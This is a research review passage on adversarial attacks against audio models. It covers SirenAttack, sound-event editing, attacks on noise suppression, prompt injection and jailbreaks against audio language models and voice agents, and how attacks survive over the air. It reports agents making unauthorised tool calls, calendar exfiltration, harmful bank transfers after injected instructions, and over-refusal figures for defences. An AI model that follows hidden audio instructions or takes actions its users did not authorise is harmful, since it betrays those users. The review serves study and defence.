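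Emotion recognition has its own security review, *Speech emotion recognition systems and their security aspects* (2024), which goes through possible cyber-attacks and concludes that existing mechanisms can address only 30% of them. That figure is a share of the attacks the review lists, so it doesn't measure how often any of them would happen or succeed. But because the review exists, emotion recognition is less neglected than the surveys of audio attacks suggest.

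### One attack on several tasks

Du and colleagues tested SirenAttack on several kinds of system. The black-box version keeps 25 candidate perturbations, tries each on the model, and moves them all towards the best found so far. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its gradients. Every attack in the table was targeted.

| Task | Success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One-word commands | 84–95% | 14–22 dB |
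| Longer synthetic commands | 89–94% | 15–18 dB |
| Which of ten speakers | 92–99% | 15–23 dB |
| Passing off a threatening sound as harmless | 80–93% | 13–22 dB |
| Music genre | 89–91% | 15–17 dB |

SirenAttack's abstract highlights a 99.45% success rate on the IEMOCAP data against ResNet18, a standard image network adapted to sound. The task was to identify which of ten people was talking. Although IEMOCAP is best known for emotion research, SirenAttack wasn't tested on emotion recognition. The perturbation was the quietest in the table, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB, and each clip took about six and a half minutes to prepare.

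For sound events, Du and colleagues chose pairs of sounds where an attacker would want a dangerous sound to pass as a normal one, such as a gunshot labelled as a dog's bark. A white-box version of the method, tested only on speech recognition, used the same search to find a starting point for gradient steps and made DeepSpeech output the chosen command every time.

Du and colleagues claimed to have made the first systematic study of adversarial audio for various end-to-end systems. This is a fair claim about breadth, but they were not the first to attack music. Gong and Poellabauer note that Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen did so in 2015. Subramanian and colleagues also published attacks on sound event classifiers in 2019.

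The black-box setting is less realistic than it looks because, with the reported parameters, preparing one clip could take up to 225,000 queries (25 candidates, up to 30 rounds per search and up to 300 searches). An attacker could run these unnoticed on a private copy of the model, but a company would probably notice that many queries to its service.

The evidence on audibility covers only the one-word commands. Two hundred English speakers recognised 93.5% of the original commands and 92% of the altered ones, but 38.5% described the altered clips as a little noisy and 10.5% as noisy. Du and colleagues call the attack stealthy because most who heard noise blamed their loudspeakers or something else rather than the recording. Nobody tested whether people would notice the change to a gunshot or a song, and some of the sound event attacks needed louder perturbations. At 13 dB, a perturbation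 has more than a fifth of the signal's amplitude.

### Adding and deleting sounds

A sound event detector can report several overlapping sounds. An attacker who wants to hide breaking glass must remove it from the detector's output without changing the other detections, because a sudden burst of false reports of dogs and alarms might make an operator suspicious.

Su and colleagues split the attack into two goals. The attacker minimises

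$$L_{\text{target}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{rest}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is large while the chosen sound is still reported wrongly from the attacker's point of view, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is large when anything else in the output changes. They set $\alpha$ to 10 for an older detector and 50 for a newer one, ATST-SED, and confined the perturbation to the three seconds they wanted to edit. The attack was white-box, and they tested it on 1,000 clips supplied as files.

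The abstract reports "editing precision" of 94.56% for the older detector and 99.11% for ATST-SED. Editing precision is the share of the whole output, across all moments and all types of sound, that ends up as the attacker intended. It is not a success rate, because the attacker intends nearly all of the output to stay the same. The other figures in the paper imply that the part to be edited was only about 2% of the output for the older detector and 3% for ATST-SED. Leaving the recording alone would therefore have scored about 98% on the older detector, which is higher than the attack scored, and about 97% on ATST-SED.

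The share of target frames that changed is more informative. The new attack changed 82% of them on the older detector and 92% on ATST-SED, and unintentionally changed 5.2% and 0.7% of everything else. Carlini and Wagner's method, adapted to the same task, changed more of the target frames (91% and 99%) but also more of the rest (12.2% and 3.6%).

Even 92% may not be enough for a burglar. If the detector still reports breaking glass for 8% of a three-second target, it does so for about a quarter of a second. That might be enough to trigger an alarm, depending on how long a sound must last before the alarm company's software reacts. The 92% is also an average, so it could combine complete successes with complete failures.

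Su and colleagues found the older detector harder to attack and suggest that combining several models made it more resistant. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they allowed a perturbation two and a half times as large for ATST-SED and tested the two detectors on different recordings.

They measure audibility by signal-to-noise ratio, which was 20 dB for the older detector and 13.6 dB for ATST-SED. Both figures are averages over the whole clip, although the perturbation lasts only three seconds. In a ten-second clip of even loudness, the ratio during those three seconds would be about 5 dB lower. For ATST-SED that is roughly 8 dB, which means the perturbation would have nearly 40% of the signal's amplitude, and a person standing nearby would very likely hear it.

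### Turning clear speech into gibberish

Schwarzer and colleagues used added noise to make four open-source noise suppression models turn intelligible speech into gibberish, although models designed to remove noise should be hard to attack this way. The attacks worked even when the recording had almost no background noise to hide the perturbation.

Much of the difficulty was in choosing the attack's objective. If the attacker maximises the squared difference between the output and the clean speech, as in earlier attacks, the model often leaves the noise in, and people can still follow the words. If the attacker maximises the errors of a speech recogniser run on the output, the attack ends up fooling the recogniser. Schwarzer and colleagues instead minimised the score from a standard intelligibility formula, which contains no neural network that the attack could fool.

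They also took more care over audibility than anyone else who attacked these tasks. Like Schönherr and colleagues, they hid the perturbation under louder sounds, but they kept it at least 12 dB below the masking threshold, which the earlier attack could exceed. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then tried to tell attacked recordings from the originals, before any noise removal. They were right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and a cautious statistical test couldn't rule out guessing. With only 12 pairs of clips, the test could easily have missed a small difference, and some listeners did much better than average, as did listeners overall on some clips. The effect on the output was much clearer, as the same researchers could transcribe a good part of the attacked recordings before noise removal but almost nothing afterward.

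The human tests left out Full-SubNet+, which resisted the attack best. Its gradients often reached a magnitude of 10<sup>30</sup> or more, too large for the computer to handle reliably. WaveRNN had the opposite problem, with gradients that shrank to nothing. Neither problem makes a network safe. Gong and Poellabauer got around WaveRNN's vanishing gradients by using a substitute network, and Schwarzer and colleagues think Full-SubNet+ may be more vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

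The attack still has substantial limits. Each attack took about an hour on a powerful graphics card and worked on one recording of at most ten seconds. A single perturbation designed for many sentences did little harm. Attempts to make the model output a different sentence scored well on the intelligibility formula, but people could barely make out the new words, so an attacker could destroy a message but not replace it with a fake one.

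Schwarzer and colleagues argue that safety-critical channels carry a small set of stock phrases, such as evacuation orders and air-traffic clearances, so an attacker can prepare for them. This argument works much better for a pre-recorded evacuation message, which is identical every time, than for live speech. The perturbation depends on the sound wave, so knowing the words isn't enough when two controllers reading the same clearance produce different waves.

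This line of research is small. Schwarzer and colleagues cite one earlier attack on speech enhancement and two on source separation, including one by Takahashi and colleagues. The speech enhancement attack tested two models with audible perturbations.

### Faster attacks through a codec

Most of the attacks so far need seconds, minutes or hours for each recording. Bhattacharya and colleagues moved nearly all of that computation into training a network, the generator, which then makes each adversarial example in a single pass. Their method uses a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into a much shorter list of numbers, its latent representation, and then rebuilds the sound from it. They trained the generator, which is separate from the codec, to alter these numbers so that the rebuilt sound would fool one particular model. Training needs full access to that model.

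| Task | Any wrong answer | Chosen answer | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word commands | 96.6% | 77.7% | 6.7 ms |
| City sounds, such as sirens | 99.1% | 97.2% | 3.9 ms |
| Type of place, such as a park | 100% | 94.1% | 5.6 ms |
| Speaker verification | 100% | 99.8% | 3.5 ms |

The new method's main advance is speed. On the speaker verification model, an iterative attack of the kind Carlini and Wagner developed took 66 seconds per clip, almost 19,000 times as long as the new method. The iterative attack did slightly better at making the model name a chosen type of place, and an older generator that worked on the sound wave did much better on commands, at 93.6%.

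Bhattacharya and colleagues consider the method well suited to live audio, but in these experiments the generator worked on complete clips, some ten seconds long. Someone attacking a live microphone can't alter sound that has already reached it, however fast the computation is.

The paper also gives no signal-to-noise ratio and no listening test, so the success rates are hard to interpret. The limits on the perturbation apply to the codec's numbers and are a poor guide to its loudness. If the rebuilt clip no longer sounds like a park, a classifier that fails to recognise a park has not really made a mistake. The codec also changes the sound slightly by itself, and the paper doesn't report how the models did on clips that had passed through it without a perturbation. The high success rate for attacks that aim at a chosen answer shows that the generator can steer the models, but a listener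 might notice every one of these attacks.

### Does less depend on these tasks?

Research on tasks other than transcription and identity has not concentrated on those where an attack would do the most harm. This weakens the argument that the literature on them is thin because researchers rightly focus on transcription and identity, which matter more. Researchers were attacking music systems by 2015, and Liu and colleagues were still studying such attacks ten years later, although a wrongly labelled song does little harm. Ntalampiras, a co-author of the 2024 emotion experiments, published an attack on audio surveillance in 2022 and one on the acoustic monitoring of industrial machines in 2023. Su and colleagues give surveillance and industrial monitoring as reasons for their own work in 2025, yet cite neither paper. The availability of public recordings and ready-made models probably explains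 the choice of targets better than importance does, since labelled songs are easy to download and factories seldom publish recordings of their machines breaking down.

The risk to medical sound analysis and song identification is harder to judge, because none of the experiments described here attacked a system that analyzes coughs or heartbeats, or one that matches a recording to a catalogue of songs. Other studies may have done so. Su and colleagues list healthcare among the uses of sound event detection. Gong and Poellabauer mention medical diagnosis from speech as a reason for concern, but they tested only gender, emotion and identity recognition.

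For emotion recognition, the defence is about half right. Facchinetti and colleagues list possible harms that include a missed case of depression, a truthful suspect taken for a liar and a nervous job applicant taken for a hostile one. These would be serious, but listing them doesn't show who would plant a perturbation in the recording or how. The speakers themselves have the easiest access, and they have a much simpler method. If a call centre moves angry callers up the queue, a caller can pretend to be angry. The systems in the 2024 experiments had no examples from which to learn the difference between real and pretended anger, because they were trained entirely on actors and Facchinetti and colleagues dropped anger from all three collections, partly to balance the data.

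The defence fails for alarms. A burglar has an obvious reason to hide the sound of breaking glass, and someone with a gun has a reason to make the system mistake a shot for a barking dog. Both could try cruder methods, such as disabling the microphone, but a security company may notice a dead microphone sooner than a missing entry in a list of sounds. Machine monitoring has a similar weakness. If a saboteur hides the sound of a failing bearing, there may be no one close enough to hear the attack, in which case it hardly needs to be inaudible.

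It fails for noise suppression too, at least where people can't ask the speaker to repeat the message. Gibberish that would be a nuisance on a video call could lead to a death on a firefighter's radio, and the sender may not know anything is wrong, because the speech is clear until the noise suppressor processes it. Hearing aids may be the most exposed use if manufacturers adopt these models, since people would wear the aids all day and might blame the gibberish on their own hearing.

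## Attacks on audio language models and voice agents

Developers are turning audio language models into voice agents by giving them memory and tools, such as a calendar or an email account. A misleading sound can then cause an action as well as a wrong answer.

### How sound reaches the language model

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and sound must be converted to that form. Wang, Kang and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this in their survey of agents on local devices.

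The oldest way to give speech to a language model is through a transcript, which a speech recogniser writes and the model reads. The model never receives the speaker's tone or the background noise, so an attacker can influence it only by changing the words. But any attack on the recogniser can do that, and the model can't check the transcript against the sound. *You Are the Trigger*, a paper from October 2026, demonstrates the problem with a tampered recogniser that added an instruction to make a bank transfer whenever a chosen person spoke (the actress Judi Dench, in the test). Four unmodified agents read the transcripts in a test environment, and all four made harmful transfers. Screening the transcripts might not help, because the added instruction would look like the customer's own request.

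Other systems skip the transcript. An encoder $E$ turns each short stretch of the recording $x$ into a list of numbers, called features, and a small adapter $A$ converts these into the same format as word embeddings. The language model receives $A(E(x))$ alongside the user's text. SALMONN and Qwen-Audio work this way. The features preserve tone, accent and sounds other than speech, so the model can answer questions about them. But gradients can be computed all the way back to the sound wave, as in other end-to-end systems, and there is no transcript for a text filter to check.

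The remaining way is to turn sound into discrete tokens. The system compares the features at each moment, $e_t$, with a fixed codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest entry:

$$z_t = \arg\min_k \|e_t - c_k\|$$

Here $c_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook. SpeechGPT and Moshi treat the resulting numbers, or tokens, much like words. A slight change to the sound has no effect on a token unless it brings the features closer to a different entry, and then the token changes completely. This rounding blocks the ordinary gradient, although an attacker can approximate it.

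### From the microphone to an action

Wang, Kang and colleagues follow a sound through four stages: acoustic sensing, provenance and authority, state and reasoning, and tool and action execution. Suppose a podcast playing in a shared car contains an instruction to send the owner's calendar to a stranger. At the first stage, the microphone picks up the podcast along with the driver's voice.

At the second stage, the assistant should work out that the instruction came from the loudspeakers and has no authority. The survey writes the decision as

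$$(\hat{s}, \hat{d}) = G(x, c), \qquad \hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c)$$

The system $G$ uses the sound $x$ and the context $c$ to estimate who spoke, $\hat{s}$, and whom they were addressing, $\hat{d}$. The policy $P$ then outputs $\hat{a}$, which is 1 if it allows the operation $u$ and 0 if it forbids it. The value $a^*$ is what the same policy would output given the true speaker and addressee. Security fails when $\hat{a}=1$ and $a^*=0$.

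This definition covers the podcast but misses bad policies. If the manufacturer lets every passenger read the owner's calendar, $a^*$ is 1 for every passenger who asks, so the system has not failed by this definition, however insecure it is.

At the third stage, the instruction may enter the assistant's memory. CarMem, a memory system for in-car assistants, keeps users' preferences from one trip to the next. A false preference from the podcast could affect a different driver a week later, when nobody would connect it to its source. Researchers have planted false records in the memory of text-based agents just by sending them ordinary queries, but have rarely tried this with sound.

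At the last stage, the agent calls a tool to send the calendar. A refusal in words may not prevent this, because one study in the survey found models that declined a harmful request but made the forbidden tool call anyway. *Voice Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that a correctly written tool call may still be unauthorised, and that testers should distinguish between producing a call, sending it, and establishing what happened afterwards. Some newer models can also produce tool calls while the user is still speaking, which leaves less time to catch a mistake.

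Two other conditions affect every stage. An assistant that loses its connection may fall back on a local model with looser rules, and compressing a model to run in a car can change how it behaves under attack. Test results for the original model may therefore not apply to the one in the car.

The podcast attack is plausible at each stage, but Wang, Kang and colleagues say that studies following a sound through all the stages are still scarce. Much of the evidence about memory and tools comes from agents that read text.

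### Instructions hidden in a recording

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test with sound in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, trying an attack called AudioHijack on 13 open models. In their scenario, a user asks an assistant about a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, that an attacker has altered. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask.

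The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nine took continuous features as input, three took discrete tokens and one combined the two. For each response the attacker wanted, Chen and colleagues optimised a 15-second clip on 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. The success rates in this table are averages across models.

| What the attacker wanted | Models tested | Success rate |
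|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of misbehaviour without tools, such as refusing to help or passing on a dangerous link | 13 | 84–94% |
| An unrequested web search | 3 | 94–96% |
| Downloading a file from the attacker | 3 | 84–93% |
| Reading the calendar and emailing it to the attacker | 3 | 79% |

The abstract gives an overall range of 79% to 96%, but both figures come from the tests with tools, which covered only three of the models.

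SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook of only 1,000 entries, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to alter the sound. The other two token-based models have more than 16,300 entries each and were about as vulnerable as the models that use continuous features. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT is only one model and differs from the others in more than its codebook.

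Requiring the user to confirm every email may be a simpler protection, and developers could add it whichever model they use. The calendar attack worked 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Chen and colleagues did include commercial systems. They sent altered recordings to one model hosted by Microsoft Azure and two hosted by Mistral AI.

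| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a dangerous link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already worked on a local model. If the recordings that failed locally also failed on the hosted version, Voxtral-Mini's tool-misuse rate would drop from 65% to about 56%.

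The first two columns are also close to a white-box test, since anyone can download versions of those models and prepare the attack on them. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because, although it shares Voxtral-Mini's audio encoder, it has a different, larger language model. The attack was less successful on it for every kind of misbehaviour. The abstract calls these systems commercial voice agents, which is true only in a narrow sense, because the researchers reached them through an API and defined the tools themselves. They mention the voice features of ChatGPT and Gemini as possible targets but didn't test either, or a phone or smart speaker.

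The evidence also doesn't fully support the word "imperceptible" in the title. Chen and colleagues shaped the perturbation to resemble room echo and report signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB. But they compared each altered clip with a version of the original that already had echo added, so the ratios don't count the echo as a change. They also didn't test the clips on human listeners. People might well hear the echo without finding it suspicious, which would be enough for many attackers.

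Long recordings make the attack harder. On the smallest model, an altered stretch of 15 seconds made the model ignore the audio 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Doubling the altered stretch to 30 seconds raised the rate for the ten-minute recording to 89%. Chen and colleagues give a meeting recording as an example, but they tested nothing longer than ten minutes, and most meetings run longer than that.

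Adding a warning about injected instructions to the prompt lowered most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points. When asked to check its own answers, Voxtral-Mini caught only 28% of the attacks.

Spoken attacks can be less effective than written ones, though. *Render Before Reading* (2026) converted written prompt injections to synthetic speech. Their success rate fell from 27.3% as text to 1.3% as speech on GPT-Audio mini, and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The attacks used fixed wording from a text-based test, and nobody optimised the sound, so the results don't show that these models would resist AudioHijack. They do suggest that an attacker who reads an instruction aloud may do worse than one who types it.

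### Drowning out the picture

SoundBreak, by Hussain and colleagues, is an untargeted attack on models that process video as well as sound. The attacker adds the same ten-second perturbation to every soundtrack, repeating it for longer clips. Hussain and colleagues tried six objectives, each aimed at a different part of the model. The table shows how often each objective made VideoLLaMA2 fail multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly.

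| What the perturbation was designed to change | Answers spoiled | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The audio encoder's output | 89% | −1.8 dB |
| How much attention the model gives to sound | 56% | 0.3 dB |
| How much attention it gives to the picture | 19% | −1.0 dB |
| The pattern of its attention | 17% | 0.1 dB |
| Its internal states | 15% | 0.6 dB |
| The probability of the right answer | 10% | −11.5 dB |
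| All six together | 96% | −6.2 dB |

The paper's conclusion attributes the 96% to attacks on the encoder, but that figure comes from all six objectives combined. The encoder is still clearly the weakest point, since attacking it alone achieved most of that result.

None of these perturbations is quiet. A ratio of −6.2 dB means the perturbation has about four times the power of the original soundtrack. Hussain and colleagues say that some of the attacks have low perceptual distortion, based partly on a measure that compares spectrograms as if they were photographs. Attacks can succeed at ratios above zero, as the abstract says, but the best of those spoiled only 56% of answers.

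Loudness alone can't explain the results. The loudest perturbation did the least damage. The one aimed at the encoder was less than 1 dB louder than the one aimed at attention to the picture, but it spoiled nearly five times as many answers. With all six objectives, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, which is worse than guessing. The picture was intact, but the model evidently didn't use it instead of the audio, even for questions that the picture could have answered.

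The perturbation's effect also depended on the type of content. The version with all six objectives spoiled 59% of descriptions of home videos but only 14% of answers about musical performances. A perturbation trained on music spoiled 89% of answers about music and 2% of answers about general video.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the attacks hardly transfer between models, but their main test shows little about transfer because the attack rarely worked even on the model it was developed on. The test used the weakest objective, which spoiled 10% of answers on that model, VideoLLaMA2, and about 4% to 5% on two Qwen models. The same objective reached 93% when the researchers trained it for longer.

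The attack on the encoder gives better, though mixed, evidence. It changed VideoLLaMA2's representation of the sound more than it changed other encoders' representations. But it raised Whisper large's word error rate by 96 percentage points, even though it wasn't designed for Whisper. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to loudness. Loudness can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbation with all six objectives was even louder and did about half as much damage to Whisper.

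### Jailbreaks and the cost of preventing them

The user is the victim of a prompt injection but usually the attacker in a jailbreak. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, May 2026) reviews jailbreak research and then tests some of the methods on ten open models.

The 30 works on attacks discussed in their review give a rough idea of how quickly the subject has grown. Three are dated 2024, 13 are dated 2025 and 14 are dated 2026. At least three of the 2026 works had been circulating since 2025, so the growth was a little steadier than the dates suggest. The review also discusses 13 works on defence, three of which also appear among the attacks. That is about 2.3 works on attacks for each one on defence, compared with a median of 1.8 in Zhang's surveys of AI security, but a review of a two-year-old subject could be expected to lean towards attacks.

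Feng and colleagues compared two defences, an input filter called VoiceShield and an extra instruction telling the model to be careful. The first column of results is an average over five kinds of attack. The paper's own averages are lower because they also include harmful requests made without any attack.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered under attack | Harmful requests answered without an attack | Harmless requests refused |
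|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 7% | 17% |
| VoiceShield | 19% | 4% | 31% |
| Extra instruction | 8% | 0.3% | 46% |

The extra instruction prevents far more jailbreaks, but few companies would accept a product that refuses nearly half of harmless requests. Refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary use, since the undefended models already refused 17% of these requests, which suggests many of the requests sounded borderline. Delay is a much smaller problem, because the filter takes only about 0.14 seconds per request.

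The strongest attack got answers to 46% of harmful requests with no defence, 44% with the filter and 10% with the extra instruction. It made repeated attempts and took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for simply asking. A patient attacker could easily wait that long, but a company that watched for repeated attempts might notice.

Later work on defence aims to reduce the trade-off. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) replaces the handwritten instruction with a learned one. Its tests include noise, missing stretches of sound and a synthetic voice that speaks a wrong answer during the recording. The last test is loosely adversarial, but much easier to withstand than a perturbation optimised against the defence.

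### Few tests of complete agents

Wang, Kang and colleagues list 24 benchmarks and other evaluations relevant to audio agents, all but two of them from 2025 or 2026. Five are about jailbreaks. Six are about agents and tools, but only Aegis tests attacks on voice agents with access to tools. Four of the others don't use sound, and the fifth, Audio2Tool, measures only whether a model chooses the right tool for a spoken request. The list also includes two benchmarks for long-term memory, neither of which uses sound.

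*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) added another test of complete agents in July. Its benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, has eight scenarios and ten attack patterns in which a third party's audio plays while someone is using the agent. Benchmarks for ordinary performance are more developed. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests named commercial products on the same phone calls, with tools connected to a live database, and describes two similar benchmarks. These benchmarks measure, for example, whether an agent completes the task and truthfully reports what its tools returned. A high score can help a company choose an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent would resist an attack.

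Research has concentrated on what models say. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) likewise describes existing attack tests as mainly about unsafe responses to malicious or misleading audio. Much of the reason is probably that these tests are easier to run. A researcher can have a synthetic voice read a public list of harmful requests to an open model and grade the answers automatically. Testing an agent requires tools, accounts and a way to check what the agent did.

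Some research has examined sounds other than speech. AudioHijack and SoundBreak both used music and everyday noises, but their experiments tested questions about a recording or requests for which the recording was only a carrier. Developers have already adapted an audio language model to diagnose faults in coal-mine machinery. If such a model could also order repairs or shut down equipment, an attacker might use a false machine noise to trigger an expensive action. Wang, Kang and colleagues found no mature body of research on such agents.

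The newest commercial voice models have been tested on authority, though not in the attack studies described here. *μ-Bench* (November 2026) had several people share one agent and included GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Seeduplex 3.0. The four agents that could use tools took at least one unauthorised action, such as a request made under another user's identity, in 22% to 72% of episodes with tools. The software that runs the tools accepted whatever identity the agent gave without checking the speaker's voice. Many of these episodes still ended with the right result, so an ordinary test of task completion would have counted them as successes. Requiring every action to be authorised as well lowered GPT-Realtime-2's score from 65.4% to 52.5%.

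Nobody in *μ-Bench* was trying to deceive the agents. If an agent mixes up which users have what authority even when they are all honest, an attacker in the same room may be able to mislead it without an adversarial perturbation or a cloned voice.

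## Whether attacks survive the air, the telephone and an unknown model

Most of the success rates so far come from experiments that passed an audio file directly to a model the attacker could download. To open a smart lock or fool a bank's telephone line, an attacker has to send the sound through the air or a phone network, which changes it, and the model at the other end is usually secret. Researchers disagree about how much protection these obstacles give, and that disagreement accounts for much of the dispute about how serious adversarial risk is.

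### What happens to the sound on the way

An attack played over the air first loses strength at the loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of attacks on speech recognition that optimising an attack often adds large spikes to the recording, and loudspeakers reproduce these spikes badly. They knew of no systematic study of how much this weakens an attack.

Sound in a room weakens with distance, mixes with background noise and bounces off walls and furniture, so the microphone picks up many overlapping copies. A reflection that travels one metre further than the direct sound arrives about 3 milliseconds later, or 47 samples at the usual rate of 16,000 per second. The two copies reinforce each other at some pitches and cancel at others. At 4,000 hertz, lengthening the reflected path by just over four centimetres turns reinforcement into cancellation, so a small movement of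 the device can change which parts of a perturbation get through. The microphone then adds electrical noise, and the device may filter the signal or cut out silences before the network processes it.

A telephone call is harsher on an attack than air in some ways. A traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so the line removes anything an attacker hides above that range. The codec that compresses the call discards more detail, and packets of sound can arrive late or not at all.

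Recognisers cope with ordinary speech under the same conditions. But Abdullah and colleagues note that conditions that barely affect a spoken command can ruin a perturbation, which depends on much finer details of the sound wave.

Attackers allow for the room by simulating it. A room's impulse response is what a microphone there would record after a single sharp click, so it contains every echo. Combining it with a recording, through an operation called convolution, gives roughly what the microphone would record if a loudspeaker played that recording. The attacker then optimises the perturbation over many simulated rooms at once:

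$$\text{minimise } \; \mathbb{E}_{h,n}\big[\text{loss}\big(h * (x+\eta) + n,\; t\big)\big] + c\,\|\eta\|^2$$

Here $h$ is an impulse response drawn at random from a collection, $*$ is convolution, $n$ is random noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. As before, $x$ is the recording, $\eta$ the perturbation and $t$ the attacker's target phrase. A perturbation that works in only one room does badly on this average, so the optimisation favours features that survive in most rooms. Some attackers add only the random noise, to avoid depending on a model of one room or device.

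Hardening a perturbation in this way often makes it louder. CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 18.6 dB as a file but only 1.3 to 1.5 dB over the air, according to Chen and colleagues. At 1.4 dB, the perturbation has about 85% of the song's amplitude. The ratio for Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack on commercial devices, fell less, from 9 to 13 dB down to 8 to 12 dB. Two attacks built with simulated rooms reached 24 to 28 dB, so the added loudness varies by attack.

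Distance is another weakness. Abdullah and colleagues list clean-sounding attacks, all of which worked from at most two metres away, but estimate that a loudspeaker in an average American bedroom could be about six metres from the device. Chen and colleagues say that most researchers tested in rooms or offices where conditions hardly changed, and that attacks developed in simulated rooms may not work in a car or on a street.

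### Transfer between models trained from scratch

Perturbations built on one image model often transfer to another. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether this is also true of speech models, under conditions that should have made transfer easy.

Researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting weights. They chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make one copy output phrases such as "open the door". With 11 phrases, this produced 17,243 adversarial examples. None made another copy output the target phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts.

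They next trained copies with the same seed, and still nothing transferred. They blame the graphics cards, which introduce tiny random differences that make identical training runs drift apart. A second attack algorithm produced about 240,000 more examples, again without a single transfer. (Their table lists nine phrases for this attack, but the total leaves one out. All nine add up to about 304,000.)

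The totals overstate the evidence because many of the examples are successive versions of the same attack. Even so, the 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase in the first experiment amount to a lot of failures. Some perturbations did transfer when the attacker chose a very easy target, the transcript that the model already ranked second most likely. The transfer rate was 6.5% for the quieter examples and 40% for the louder ones.

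Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time. They suspected that the failed examples were overfitted to one model, and that an attack designed to work over the air would also transfer better. They used the same basic method on an early version of DeepSpeech, added a noise model, and tried to hide ten phrases in a two-second clip of a song. Five transferred to at least one other system.

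| Phrase | Worked on the original model | Also worked on a newer DeepSpeech | Also worked on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

Microsoft's service output the phrase for 325 of these 439 examples, or 74%. But the test was lenient, because it counted a transfer if the phrase was anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten. Only fragments of the other five phrases transferred. The perturbations were also loud, at 25% to 64% of the song's amplitude.

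Oddly, a different company's product was easier to fool than a newer version of the same recogniser. Perhaps perturbations this loud contained something close to ordinary speech, which a good recogniser would tend to transcribe. Chen and colleagues noticed that hidden words had more natural timing in shorter clips, and their two-second clips gave the best results. They report no listening test for this experiment, so people might have made out the words too.

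The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Quiet perturbations that depend on the quirks of one network hardly ever make another network output the chosen sentence, but louder ones with the features of real speech sometimes do.

In a follow-up study, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the cause of the limited transfer. On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a tiny recogniser for nine spoken numbers. With this recogniser, 42% of targeted examples transferred between identically trained copies, and they then changed one factor at a time.

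| Change to the small recogniser | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the standard spectral features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, not a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

Long transcripts seem to protect speech recognisers, because a perturbation has to produce every word correctly on a network it wasn't made for. Speaker verification, emotion recognition and many sound classifiers give a single answer, so the failed attacks on DeepSpeech are little evidence that these systems are safe. Learned features also raised the transfer rate, which suggests that end-to-end systems may be somewhat easier to attack in this way. But the recogniser was far simpler than any product, and the attack didn't limit how loud the perturbation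 could be, so the percentages mean little outside the experiment.

### Models with a common ancestor

The DeepSpeech copies all started from random weights, but many developers now download a large pretrained model and train it further on their own recordings, which is called fine-tuning. Abdullah and colleagues had already allowed for an exception in such cases. CommanderSong had transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek, a commercial recogniser, and they suspected that iFlytek was running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

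In early 2022, Olivier and Raj complained that most attack papers still tested the same few older recognisers. Later that year, in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested newer ones that had learned from unlabelled speech before learning to transcribe. They built perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, and used a third model to decide when to stop. They then tested the 85 altered recordings on 12 other models.

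| Models tested | Match with the chosen sentence | Word error rate, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without this kind of pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. A score of 50% means that the model transcribed about half of the attacker's words correctly, which might not be enough to trigger any command. The contrast with DeepSpeech is still large. Abdullah, who had led the work that found no transfer, was a co-author.

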